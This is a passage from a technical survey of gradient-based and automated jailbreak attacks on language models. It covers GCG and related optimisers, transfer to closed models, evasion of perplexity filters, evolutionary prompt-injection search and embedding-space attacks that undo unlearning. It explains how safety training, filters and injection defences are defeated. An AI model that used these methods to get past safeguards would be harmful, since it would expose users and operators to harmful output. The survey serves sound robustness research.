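The gradient is used only to choose which swaps to test, so its errors do limited harm. Suppose only 1% of the shortlisted swaps would lower the loss. An attacker who tests one at random fails 99% of the time, but one who tests 512 at random fails only about 0.6% of the time, because 0.99⁵¹² is about 0.006. Likewise, in the three-token vocabulary, testing both alternatives finds the good token that the gradient alone never reaches. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's gradient with a prediction of it that takes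 less compute, on the grounds that the trial runs make an exact gradient unnecessary.

The number of candidates had been growing for years. HotFlip, a text attack from 2017, used the same gradient estimate but, as *GlitchMiner* points out, tried only one replacement per round. Its successor, AutoPrompt, tested a batch of replacements, but all at a single position chosen in advance. GCG differs from AutoPrompt only in spreading the batch over all positions. With the same number of trial runs, this change raised the success rate at making Vicuna produce an exact harmful string from 25% to 88%.

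A greedy search that changes one token at a time can test candidate swaps and still reach a suffix that no single swap improves, even though a much better suffix exists. When Cardoso and colleagues used GCG in their interpretability work, its success depended strongly on the starting prompt, and prompts optimised in parallel often ended with very different losses.

### Success on open models

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, the method from *Hard Prompts Made Easy*. They attacked the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, a Meta model with more thorough safety training than Vicuna.

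| Goal and model | GBDA | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string, Vicuna | 0% | 0% | 25% | 88% |
| Exact harmful string, Llama-2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 57% |
| One suffix per request, Vicuna | 4% | 11% | 95% | 99% |
| One suffix per request, Llama-2 | 0% | 0% | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix for 100 new requests, Vicuna | 6% | 3% | 98% | 98% |
| One suffix for 100 new requests, Llama-2 | 0% | 1% | 35% | 84% |

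The last two rows give results for a single suffix that was optimised on 25 requests at once, by adding up their losses, and then tested on 100 requests not used in the search.

These results confirmed the conjecture for Vicuna within about a month. The 8% and 88% figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ from those of Carlini and colleagues, but GBDA did badly in both papers. Vicuna was not robust, since it could be made to comply with 99% of requests. AutoPrompt reached 95% on the same task, which is a little embarrassing for the field because the method dates from 2020. An old method with the right target and a large enough batch would have been enough to break Vicuna.

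The Llama-2 rows suggest that GCG also missed suffixes that would have worked. Suffixes optimised for a single request worked 56% of the time, while one suffix optimised over many requests worked on 84% of held-out requests. Each single-request search could have chosen that shared suffix, so an ideal search would have succeeded at least as often. The two sets of requests differed, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Optimising over many requests probably kept the search from getting stuck.

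### From open models to closed ones

The transfer results attracted the most attention. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna, in some runs together with Guanaco, another open model, and then tried them on commercial models whose weights they did not have. The last column counts an attack as successful if any of four suffixes worked, including one made by joining the other three.

| Closed model | Request alone | Best single short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
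|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at 87.9% and 53.6%. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, and Zou and colleagues suspect that this helped the suffixes transfer to the GPT models. In the second half of an optimisation run, the loss on the open models kept falling slowly while success on the closed ones declined, which suggests that the suffixes were overfitting to the models used in the search.

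Transfer between models was inconsistent. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the procedure and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. On average, the suffixes did not raise the success rate on Llama-2-Chat 7B, Gemma 7B or one version of Starling, which had all been trained for safety using human or AI preferences. Suffixes made for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat did not reliably work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa.

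Even direct attacks on these models often failed. Three suffixes optimised on the larger Llama-2-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Part of the disagreement with Zou and colleagues may come from their string-matching test, which Meade and colleagues call brittle and replaced with a stricter judge. Much of it seems to be luck, because results varied widely between runs. Meade and colleagues say they have shown only that GCG doesn't reliably find suffixes that transfer to such models and have not ruled out that they exist, a caution the brute-force test supports.

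### Filtering out gibberish

GCG suffixes usually look like random fragments of words, code and punctuation. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, asked whether a very simple filter could catch them. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

log perplexity = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

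If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Gibberish can push it into the thousands. The filter blocks any prompt above a threshold, which Jain and colleagues set at the highest perplexity among the plain harmful requests in their dataset. A second version checks the prompt in windows of ten tokens, so that a short run of gibberish isn't averaged out by a long, fluent request.

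Both versions of the filter caught essentially every GCG suffix on five models, including Vicuna, where the attack had worked 79% of the time without a filter. They also blocked between 6% and 9% of ordinary prompts on average, which is too many to justify rejecting every flagged prompt. Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

Experience with images would suggest that such a filter fails as soon as the attacker knows about it. The attacker simply adds fluency to the goal and minimises

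(1 − α) · L_target + α · L_perplexity

where α sets the weight on fluency. Against image defences, optimisers deal with combined goals like this easily. GCG could not. At α = 0.1, its suffixes nearly always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and a larger α made the attack useless. Jain and colleagues concluded that filters may be worth more for text than they ever were for images, because text optimisers are weak and expensive. They estimated that GCG costs five to six orders of magnitude more than an image attack, and proposed limiting attackers by their number of model runs rather than by the size of their changes.

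However, one of their own results suggests that the search may have been at fault. Suffixes of 10 tokens succeeded 52% of the time, and suffixes of 20 tokens only 32%. There are far more possible 20-token suffixes, so a good search should do at least as well with them. Jain and colleagues correctly explain that a longer suffix enlarges the search space while the budget stays the same, but Athalye and colleagues list the same pattern among the signs of a failing attack on images.

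A better adaptation came from *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025), which built a filter from counts of how often one token follows another in a trillion tokens of text. The filter checks windows of eight tokens and lets through 99.9% of natural ones. Unmodified GCG suffixes almost never got past it. The adapted GCG discards every candidate swap that would fail the filter, instead of adding fluency to the loss. This resembles the projection in PGD.

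With that change, GCG's average success over ten open models fell only from 28% to 24%. Boreiko and colleagues also adapted PRS, an attack that places the request in a hand-designed template and improves a suffix by random swaps, without using gradients. Its average fell from 89% to 82%. They then tested PRS on Llama-2 7B against a windowed filter like that of Jain and colleagues, which uses the model's own perplexity. The attack succeeded in 62% of cases, the same rate as against the token-pair filter. It needed about seven times as much computation as with no filter, because the model had to run an extra check on every candidate.

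Jain and colleagues count that extra computation as protection, but Boreiko and colleagues say it gives a false sense of robustness, since the successful prompts still exist and a better-funded attacker will find them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) agrees, arguing that a defence a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is not comparable to a cipher that nobody has enough computing power to break. This objection seems right for a sevenfold increase in computation. An increase of many orders of magnitude would be different, but nobody has shown that a filter imposes one on every method of attack.

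Filters reduce attack success when operators are willing to reject a larger share of ordinary text. PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2 7B when the threshold passed 95% of natural windows instead of 99.9%. But some attacks don't produce gibberish. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) assembled suffixes from phrases to which the model assigns high probability. A perplexity filter reduced its success rate from 76.9% to 76.0%, and GCG's from 64.7% to 1.0%.

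### Attackers that write sentences

People trying to get around a refusal don't normally swap tokens. Zou and colleagues took the requests on which their suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5 and gave a team member 30 seconds to reword each one. Nearly all of the requests then worked. Asking for a tutorial instead of instructions was often enough.

Researchers have tried to automate this by having one language model write prompts for another. Early versions were not obviously an improvement. One of them, PAIR, has an attacking model repeatedly rewrite the request. In the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, its success rate averaged 13% over the ten models, well below even the filtered version of GCG. The attacking model was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, and a more capable model might have done better.

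In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported much more capable attacks on 12 published defences. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences were against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which a malicious third party plants instructions. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

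They tested GCG against only one defence, a protective prompt called RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time. An attacking language model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against the same defence. They didn't use gradient attacks on the other defences because they considered such attacks too unreliable on text. So the paper gives expert opinion against GCG but very little data on it.

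An evolutionary search produced the attacks on most of the prompt-injection defences. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads a selection of earlier attempts together with the target's responses and writes new ones. A second model scores each result from 1 to 10, which separates near misses from complete failures. Good attempts go into a pool that supplies the next round. The search plays the same role as GCG's loop, but its proposals come from a language model instead of a gradient, and it needs at most 800 queries to the target. Each query runs a whole assistant with its tools, so it takes more computation than one of GCG's 256,000 trial runs. The resulting text reads like an office memo or a system notice. Detectors trained to recognise injections mostly miss it, and a perplexity filter would be unlikely to flag it.

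Human attackers still did better, at least as a group. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the automated search was run on 29 of the same scenarios. In each of these, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. A strong individual and a good automated attacker performed about equally well in 2025, and part of the group's advantage came from having so many people try.

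Nasr and colleagues point out that the order is reversed for images, where simple programs such as PGD break defences far more effectively than any person could. People can't intuit which pixels to shift by two brightness levels, but they know a great deal about persuasion and misdirection, and language models have learned much of this from them.

### Newer models

Nasr and colleagues also ran their search against models without added defences. The fixed attack in the table is a standard injection prompt from the benchmark.

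| Model, no added defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Newer models have since replaced these, but the GPT-5 Mini row shows how misleading a fixed test can be. The model is perfectly robust in the first column but fails in three cases out of four in the second. It was still clearly harder to attack than the other two. Adding a defence that marks which text to trust reduced the search's success to 47%, though Nasr and colleagues expect that several parallel runs would raise it again. People in the human competition succeeded by trying repeatedly. In one undefended scenario, only 0.2% of their submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked, compared with 14.3% against Grok 4.

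GCG itself no longer works well. Li and Liu tested 13 open models, including some from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families released in 2025. They appended a GCG suffix to each request, followed by the words "Sure, here's". Averaged over the 13 models, this succeeded 34.6% of the time. Appending only "Sure, here's" succeeded 35.0% of the time, so on average the suffix added nothing.

A low success rate for GCG on a recent model is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust. On Llama 3 8B, Boreiko and colleagues measured 9% for GCG and 95% for PRS, using the same requests and the same judge. Testing the model with GCG alone would have repeated the mistake that the brute-force test exposed in 2023. Newer models do differ in how well they resist a given attack. With eight tries per request, Li and Liu's fluent suffixes succeeded on 91.5% of requests to Qwen3 32B and 37.9% of those to Gemma 3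 27B.

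## Relaxing the choice of token so that gradients work

GBDA and PEZ, which scored close to zero against aligned chatbots in 2023, were attempts to apply ordinary gradient descent to text. GCG needs hundreds of trial runs for every token it changes. A continuous relaxation is faster because it adjusts all positions of a prompt at once with a single gradient, as PGD does with pixels, and converts the result back to real tokens later. That conversion can raise the loss, and this relaxation gap took it from zero to 0.81 in the three-token example. GBDA and PEZ never matched GCG, but some newer relaxations did, and in 2026 AI agents built a very strong token search on top of one of them.

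### GBDA: sampling tokens at a temperature

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced GBDA, the gradient-based distributional attack. It optimises a table of scores Θ instead of a single prompt, with a row for each position and a column for each token. For 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is a million numbers. A softmax turns each row into probabilities:

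πᵢⱼ = exp(Θᵢⱼ) / Σᵥ exp(Θᵢᵥ)

Drawing one token per row gives a random prompt, and the attacker wants the table whose prompts have the lowest average loss.

That objective has no relaxation gap. It averages the losses of real prompts, so it can't fall below the loss of the best one. The trouble is that drawing a token has no derivative. GBDA therefore replaces the draw with a smooth imitation, the Gumbel-softmax:

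wᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T)

Here g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and T is the temperature. Picking the token with the highest noisy score would be equivalent to sampling from π. The softmax gives that token the largest weight instead of all the weight, so the model receives a weighted average of the token embeddings.

The temperature sets how close the mixture comes to a real token. Suppose three tokens have noisy scores of 2, 1 and 0. The last column shows how fast the top token's weight changes with its own score.

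| Temperature | Weights | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37%, 33%, 30% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 99.995%, 0.005%, almost 0% | 0.0005 |

At a high temperature, the model processes a blend that resembles no token, so a low loss is little evidence of how real prompts would perform. At a low temperature, the input is close to a real token, but the gradient nearly vanishes, much as it did between the thresholds of thermometer encoding. The exceptions are samples where the noise happens to give two tokens nearly equal scores.

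A low temperature doesn't make the search converge on one prompt either. Individual samples can be nearly one-hot while the probabilities in π stay spread over many tokens, so the next draw may give a different prompt. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some final samples fail even when the relaxed loss is low, so they draw up to 100 prompts and stop at the first that works. This helps if π already puts most of the probability at each position on one token. If the most likely token at each of 20 positions has a probability of 90%, about 12% of draws contain all 20 of those tokens. If the probability is 50%, about one draw in a million does.

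GBDA succeeded at its intended task of fooling text classifiers with small edits. It cut the accuracy of BERT, an early language model fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic, from 95.1% to 2.5%, taking about 20 seconds per article. The best earlier attack, which swapped words without using gradients, had lowered accuracy to 10.6%. GBDA kept its edits small by penalizing clumsy wording and changes of meaning.

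Those results make the method look slightly better than it is. The attack started from a real sentence, with scores that gave each original token a probability of roughly 76% or 98%, depending on the setting, and any wrong label counted as a success. In one example, the model had to judge whether one statement about pesticide limits contradicted another. GBDA changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", and the model's answer changed from contradiction to agreement, which is arguably correct for the edited text. GBDA probably did so badly on chatbots because a chatbot attack starts from nothing useful and needs many tokens that together produce a particular reply.

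### PEZ: real tokens forward, soft vectors backward

Wen and colleagues took the idea for PEZ from research on neural networks with binary weights. Rounding such weights after every training step works poorly, so researchers learned to keep a continuous copy of each weight and update that instead. PEZ does the same with a prompt. It keeps a soft vector for each position and repeats three steps:

1. Round every soft vector to the nearest token embedding.
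2. Run the model on those real tokens and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply that gradient to the soft vectors, leaving them unrounded.

The PEZ update is P ← P − γ · ∇L(Proj(P)), where P holds the soft vectors, Proj rounds them and γ is the step size. In the three-token vocabulary, PGD with rounding got stuck at 0. PEZ adds up its steps of 0.18, so after six steps the soft value is 1.08 and the nearest token is 2.

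In PEZ, the model never processes a mixture of tokens, so every measured loss is the loss of a real prompt. The gradient, however, is approximate. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes the gradients as coming from real tokens while the soft vectors are free to drift away from them. The simplest form of BPDA uses the same approximation, which suits defences such as JPEG compression because they hardly alter the image. But a soft vector in PEZ may be far from its nearest token, and then a gradient computed at the token can be badly wrong for the vector.

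PEZ works well for recovering a text prompt from a picture. Wen and colleagues used it to search for eight tokens that would make an image generator reproduce a given image, and measured the similarity of the two images with a separate model. On a large set of web images, PEZ scored 0.697. A hand-built tool with a bank of artist names and stock phrases scored 0.707 using about 77 tokens, and 0.539 when limited to eight. Partial success counts for more in this task than in jailbreaking, because one apt word improves the score whatever the other seven are. This may be why PEZ did so poorly at jailbreaking.

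### PGD on the probability simplex

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) adapts the standard image attack by changing the set it projects onto. Each position holds a non-negative weight for every token in the vocabulary, and these weights must sum to 1. The allowed combinations form the probability simplex, which for three tokens is a triangle with a real token at each corner.

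A gradient step usually leaves the simplex. The projection subtracts the same amount ψ from every weight and replaces negative results with zero:

pᵢ = max(sᵢ − ψ, 0), with ψ chosen so that the weights sum to 1

Suppose a step produces weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.05. With ψ = 0.1, the projection returns 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the third token drops out. A softmax can't do this because it gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero weight.

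A second projection pushes the mixture towards a corner. It uses the Gini index, a measure of how mixed the weights are:

S = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

A single real token has S = 0, and an even mixture of two has S = 0.5. If S is above a chosen limit, the attack moves the weights directly away from the even mixture of the tokens that still have nonzero weight until S falls to the limit. For example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give S = 0.48, so with a limit of 0.32 the attack changes them to 0.8 and 0.2. The attack introduces this constraint gradually so that it can explore mixtures early in the search.

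After every step, the attacker also takes the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on the resulting real prompt, and keeps the best prompt so far. In one example, the two projections narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10.

The evidence for the second projection is weak. In tests on Vicuna, the basic attack reached a loss of 0.092. Letting the suffix length vary lowered the loss to 0.085, and adding the Gini limit lowered it to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01 throughout. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to the choice of the simplex.

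The headline result was the success rate on Vicuna after 60 seconds of search:

| Attack | Success after 60 seconds | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the simplex | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

In that minute, PGD took about 1,700 steps and GCG about 18. With 100 requests, the four-point difference between them could be due to chance, so the result is best read as a tie. The timing method favours PGD. Geisler and colleagues attacked 25 requests in parallel and divided the time among them, which is reasonable for testing a model in bulk, but someone with one request wouldn't get the same speed. They also tuned PGD on Vicuna, using 50 of the requests.

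The 40% for GBDA looks odd next to the 4% that Zou and colleagues measured, and Geisler and colleagues still describe GBDA as practically unable to fool aligned models. The test behind the 40% looked only for standard refusal phrases, so it probably counted many replies that avoided those phrases without giving the answer the attacker wanted.

Still, a relaxation had matched GCG for the first time, but the gap between relaxed and discrete prompts remained. Geisler and colleagues report that PGD sometimes ran for many steps without finding a better discrete prompt, and conclude that effective discrete prompts seem much harder to find than relaxed ones.

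### Pulling vectors back to where the tokens are

Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, dropped the weights altogether and optimised the suffix vectors directly. Left alone, such vectors can wander far from any token, so the method adds a penalty for distance from the average token embedding ē:

L(e₁, …, e_m) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

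After the last step, the method rounds each vector to the nearest token. Because the average embedding in the models tested is close to zero, steadily shrinking the vectors has almost the same effect as pulling them towards that average. In practice, Chacko and colleagues used an optimiser that does this.

The penalty keeps vectors in the region where tokens lie, but it doesn't pull them towards any particular token. The average embedding is not a token, just as the centre of the simplex is not a corner. Of the five methods, this one gives the least reason to expect a result near a usable prompt.

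Chacko and colleagues nevertheless reported good results on 200 harmful requests. The table uses the stricter of their two thresholds for success.

| Model | Regularised relaxation | GCG | PGD on the simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 31.5% | 10% | 7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 48% | 21% | 18.5% |
| Falcon 7B | 45.5% | 45.5% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.5% | 45% | 38.5% |
| MPT 7B | 42% | 42% | 22.5% |

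They report that their method is a hundred times as fast as GCG. But in their tests GCG succeeded only 21% of the time on Vicuna, far below the 99% that Zou and colleagues reported, and PGD succeeded 18.5% of the time, far below the 87% that Geisler and colleagues reported. They used a stricter judge and a different version of Vicuna, but they may also have run the rival attacks with poor settings or too little computation. Published success rates for these attacks vary so much between papers that a comparison is worth little unless it is run by someone who didn't develop any of the attacks.

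### ADC: fewer tokens as the attack succeeds

Adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimisation, or ADC, ties the pressure towards real tokens to the progress of the attack. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*. The search begins with several copies of the suffix, 16 by default, in which every position is a random mixture of the whole vocabulary. Each round then has four steps:

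1. Run the model on the mixtures and take one gradient step on all their weights, with strong momentum, so that past gradients keep contributing.
2. Count how many tokens of the target reply the model still predicts wrongly, and update a running average w of that count.
3. Record the heaviest token at each position, test the resulting real prompt, and keep the best one found.
4. Keep roughly the 2^w largest weights at each position and remove the rest.

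Each position may blend 1,024 tokens when the model gets ten target tokens wrong, eight when it gets three wrong, and only one, which is a real token, when it gets none wrong. The constraint is therefore loose while the attack is failing and tightens as the attack starts to work. A fixed schedule may tighten before the search has found a mixture worth rounding to real tokens, while GBDA's constant temperature never tightens the constraint at all.

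Hu and colleagues compared ADC with GCG on 200 requests from a public benchmark, using the same judge and stopping rule for both. They say ADC would take even less time if it only had to match GCG's success rate.

### Fourteen optimisers on one budget

Two broad comparisons from 2026 seem at first to disagree about whether relaxation works. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) reimplemented 14 token optimisers in one framework and tested them on four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 26B. On each model, they ran every optimiser three times on each of 15 harmful requests. Each run optimised a 20-token suffix under the same compute limit, about what an original GCG run uses. They ranked the optimisers by the lowest loss each one reached and averaged the ranks, so a score of 1 would mean that an optimiser always came first.

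PAL came first, at about 3, followed by MAC at 3.5 and GCG at 4.5. PAL and MAC are variants of GCG. PAL changes how the search samples candidates, and MAC averages gradients over successive steps. GBDA and PEZ ranked well below these three, as did two methods that build the suffix one token at a time. HotFlip, the 2017 attack that never tests its swaps, came last. The rankings by harmful answers and by loss were much the same.

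The most surprising entry is RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient. It ranked about 5, with no statistically significant difference from GCG. The gradient seems to help, since PAL beat RAL, but testing many random swaps works nearly as well as testing swaps shortlisted by the gradient.

Batch size may be part of the reason. GCG tested 512 candidates per step, MAC 256, PAL 128 and RAL 32. With the same compute limit, PAL could take about four times as many steps as GCG, and RAL about sixteen times as many. The two leaders, PAL and RAL, therefore differ from GCG in both the number of steps they take and how they choose each step, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

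The result is limited evidence about relaxation methods, because the 14 optimisers did not include PGD on the simplex or ADC. GBDA and PEZ ran with the settings from their original papers, which their designers had chosen for classifiers and image prompts, and GBDA's temperature stayed fixed throughout. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that they did not tune the optimisers for each model.

### What AI agents built from ADC

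In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents a library of 33 published attacks and asked them to write a better one. An agent read the earlier results, wrote a new optimiser, ran it and repeated the process. Each optimiser had to find 15 tokens that make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. These targets are harmless, and because they are random, an optimiser can't exploit their meaning. The loss therefore reflects only how well the optimiser searches.

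For comparison, Panfilov and colleagues automatically tuned the 25 best existing methods, with 100 trials each. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the best optimiser written by Claude Opus 4.6 reached an average loss of 0.12 per target token on the targets used in development, while the strongest tuned baseline, a GCG variant, reached 1.70. (Elsewhere the paper gives 1.41 for the best tuned baseline in development, which is still far above 0.12.) On new targets, the losses were 0.26 and 2.45, which correspond to typical probabilities of 77% and 9% for each target token.

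Claude first combined several GCG variants, which got the loss no lower than about 4. It improved substantially on its sixth attempt, when it switched to ADC and added a trick, taken from a GCG variant, that weakens the gradient at the network's normalisation layers. Another agent, Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same combination.

The changes were surprisingly small. One of Claude's strongest versions used the same effective step size as ordinary ADC, after adjusting for a difference in how the two add up their losses. It ran six copies of the suffix instead of 16, so each copy got nearly three times as many steps on the same budget. It also reduced the gradient by 15% at each normalisation layer. On new targets for Qwen, its loss was 0.41, compared with 8.62 for ADC as published.

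Other changes to ADC made it fail. When Claude replaced the shared rule for removing tokens with a separate one for each position, the loss was about 12. Rounding on the forward pass and ignoring the rounding on the backward pass, as PEZ does, gave a similar result. Claude tried each change only once, without tuning, but the results suggest that how a relaxation returns to real tokens matters a lot.

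The appendix also reports how the relaxations performed before tuning. All figures are losses on new targets, and the average covers five models.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama-2 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| PGD on the simplex | 7.12 | 3.54 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.47 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 11.21 |
| Regularised relaxation | 17.75 | 13.53 | 16.48 |
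| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 6.03 |
| Claude's best optimiser | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |

The two studies agree wherever they overlap, and GBDA and PEZ did badly in both. On Llama-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000, assigning equal probability to every token would give a loss of about 10.4. GBDA, PEZ and regularised relaxation all had higher losses than that. PGD and ADC, which Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test, did as well as GCG. Relaxations as a family are therefore neither better nor worse than token swaps, and the 2023 results reflect the weaknesses of GBDA and PEZ more than those of relaxation in general.

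The tasks differ too. A chatbot that has just read a request already assigns a fairly high probability to a helpful opening, and the suffix only has to make that opening more likely than a refusal. Ten random tokens are very unlikely to begin with. PRS, the random search that averaged 89% in the jailbreak tests of Boreiko and colleagues, had an average loss of 12.33 here, because Panfilov and colleagues had removed the hand-written template that accounted for much of its success. Regularised relaxation may have done poorly for a similar reason, since its rough suffixes might be enough to disrupt a refusal but not to produce an exact string.

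Tuning explains much of what remains, but its effects vary by model. Automatic tuning on Qwen improved ADC on that model but worsened its average over the five models. The agents could rewrite the algorithm as well as its settings, and they could draw on the whole library. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12.

Relaxation does not consistently beat token search. On Llama-2, tuned GCG still beat every optimiser that Claude wrote. In a separate run against a safety classifier, the agents' best attacks were GCG-style token searches.

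The same experiments provide a new version of the 2023 known-answer test, in which Carlini and colleagues showed that text attacks were missing known solutions. GPT-5.5, another of the agents, noticed that a 15-token suffix has room for the ten-token target itself, and that starting the search from a suffix containing the target gives a loss of 0.04 on new targets. Panfilov and colleagues left this shortcut out of the main comparison because it isn't a better way of searching. But the shortcut proves that suffixes with very low loss existed, while GCG with its usual settings stopped at 7.62. Standard attacks were still missing known solutions three years after the original test. Claude's optimiser came close to 0.04 on Qwen without this starting point, but not on Llama-2.

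The improvement carried over to a realistic attack, on a model and task that no agent had worked on. Panfilov and colleagues tested the agents' optimisers on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to ignore instructions planted in documents. The best optimisers made it output a chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned baseline.

Those attacks fed token numbers straight into the model, but converting the tokens to text and back can produce different tokens, because the tokeniser may split the string in other places. Panfilov and colleagues warn that some of their suffixes would change in this way. The same problem affected about 2% of GBDA's tokens and did little damage there. Several of the optimisers in the comparison by Ben-Tov and Sharif discard any candidate that changes when re-tokenised, which shrinks the search space but yields a prompt that somebody can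 type.

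## Attacking the embeddings directly

An embedding-space attack feeds a soft prompt directly into the network, skipping the rounding step. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) studied such attacks in *Soft Prompt Threats* as a danger of open models, whose weights anyone can download. These attacks avoid most of the difficulty of text attacks, because there is no relaxation gap and no batch of candidates to test. They work very well, but it is much less clear what their success implies about prompts made of real tokens.

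### A signed step for every number

The attack leaves the model's weights alone and appends a few free vectors e to the embedded request x. The loss L is the same as in GCG, with an agreeing opening y as its target. One update does all the work:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − α · sign(∇ₑ L(x ‖ eₜ, y))

The symbol ‖ means that the vectors follow the request. The update is the same as the PGD update for images, but without the projection. Schwinn and colleagues tried five optimisers, including Adam and plain gradient descent, and found the signed version the most stable. They used 1, 5 or 20 vectors, started from the embeddings of exclamation marks, and took 200 steps with a step size α of 0.001.

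They set no limit on the size of the change because they wanted to know the worst the model could do. But their attack takes 200 steps of 0.001, so it can't move any number in an embedding by more than 0.2.

An individual attack optimises separate vectors for each request. A universal attack looks for one set of vectors that works on many requests, by minimising the average loss:

(1/N) · Σᵢ L(xᵢ ‖ e, yᵢ)

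Individual attacks needed only nine steps on average to produce the agreeing opening, which makes them about four orders of magnitude faster than GCG.

### How 68.5% became 100%

Schwinn and colleagues tested the attack on 520 harmful requests and counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The table gives their results for individual attacks with 20 vectors.

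| Model | First agreeing reply | Any success during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.5% | 100% |
| LlamaGuard 7B | 95.8% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 93.3% | 97.9% |

With the best number of vectors for each model, the rate in the last column reaches 100% for three models and 99.4% for Vicuna. The Llama 2 result is the most informative. LlamaGuard is a safety classifier, and this version of Mistral is a base model without chat training, so neither had much tendency to refuse before the attack.

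The two columns differ in how many chances the attacker gets. For the first column, the researchers took one answer per request, at the first step where the attack triggered the agreeing opening. Llama 2 often agreed and then refused a sentence later. For the second, they checked the answer at every tenth step, 20 times per request, and counted the attack as successful if it worked at any of them. If the attack had an independent 20% chance of working at each check, it would work at least once in 20 checks about 99% of the time.

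Someone who wants one harmful answer and can read the output is right to count any success. But a comparison with GCG should use the first column, because GCG's published success rate of 56% on Llama 2 allows only one final answer per request. On that measure, the free vectors' success rate is about 12 points higher, which is a modest gain for an attacker with no constraints and far less impressive than the reduction in computation.

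Part of the success also comes from prefilling, which does not depend on the vectors. At each check, Schwinn and colleagues placed the agreeing opening in the model's reply and let the model continue from there. Prefilling is a strong attack by itself. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, found that it worked on 84.9% of harmful requests to Llama 3 8B without any optimisation.

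Universal vectors generalised well but were easy to overfit. The researchers optimised them on a quarter of the requests and tested them on the rest. The attack succeeded on at least 97.7% of the new requests in one or more checks. The vectors from the last step did worse than earlier ones, with success rates between 67% and 98% depending on the model and the number of vectors.

### Facts a model had supposedly unlearned

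Unlearning means altering a trained model to remove particular knowledge, such as private or dangerous material. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 55 simple questions, the original Llama 2 answered 34.5% correctly and the altered model 3.6%. A single attack vector, used for every question, raised the altered model's score to 30.9%.

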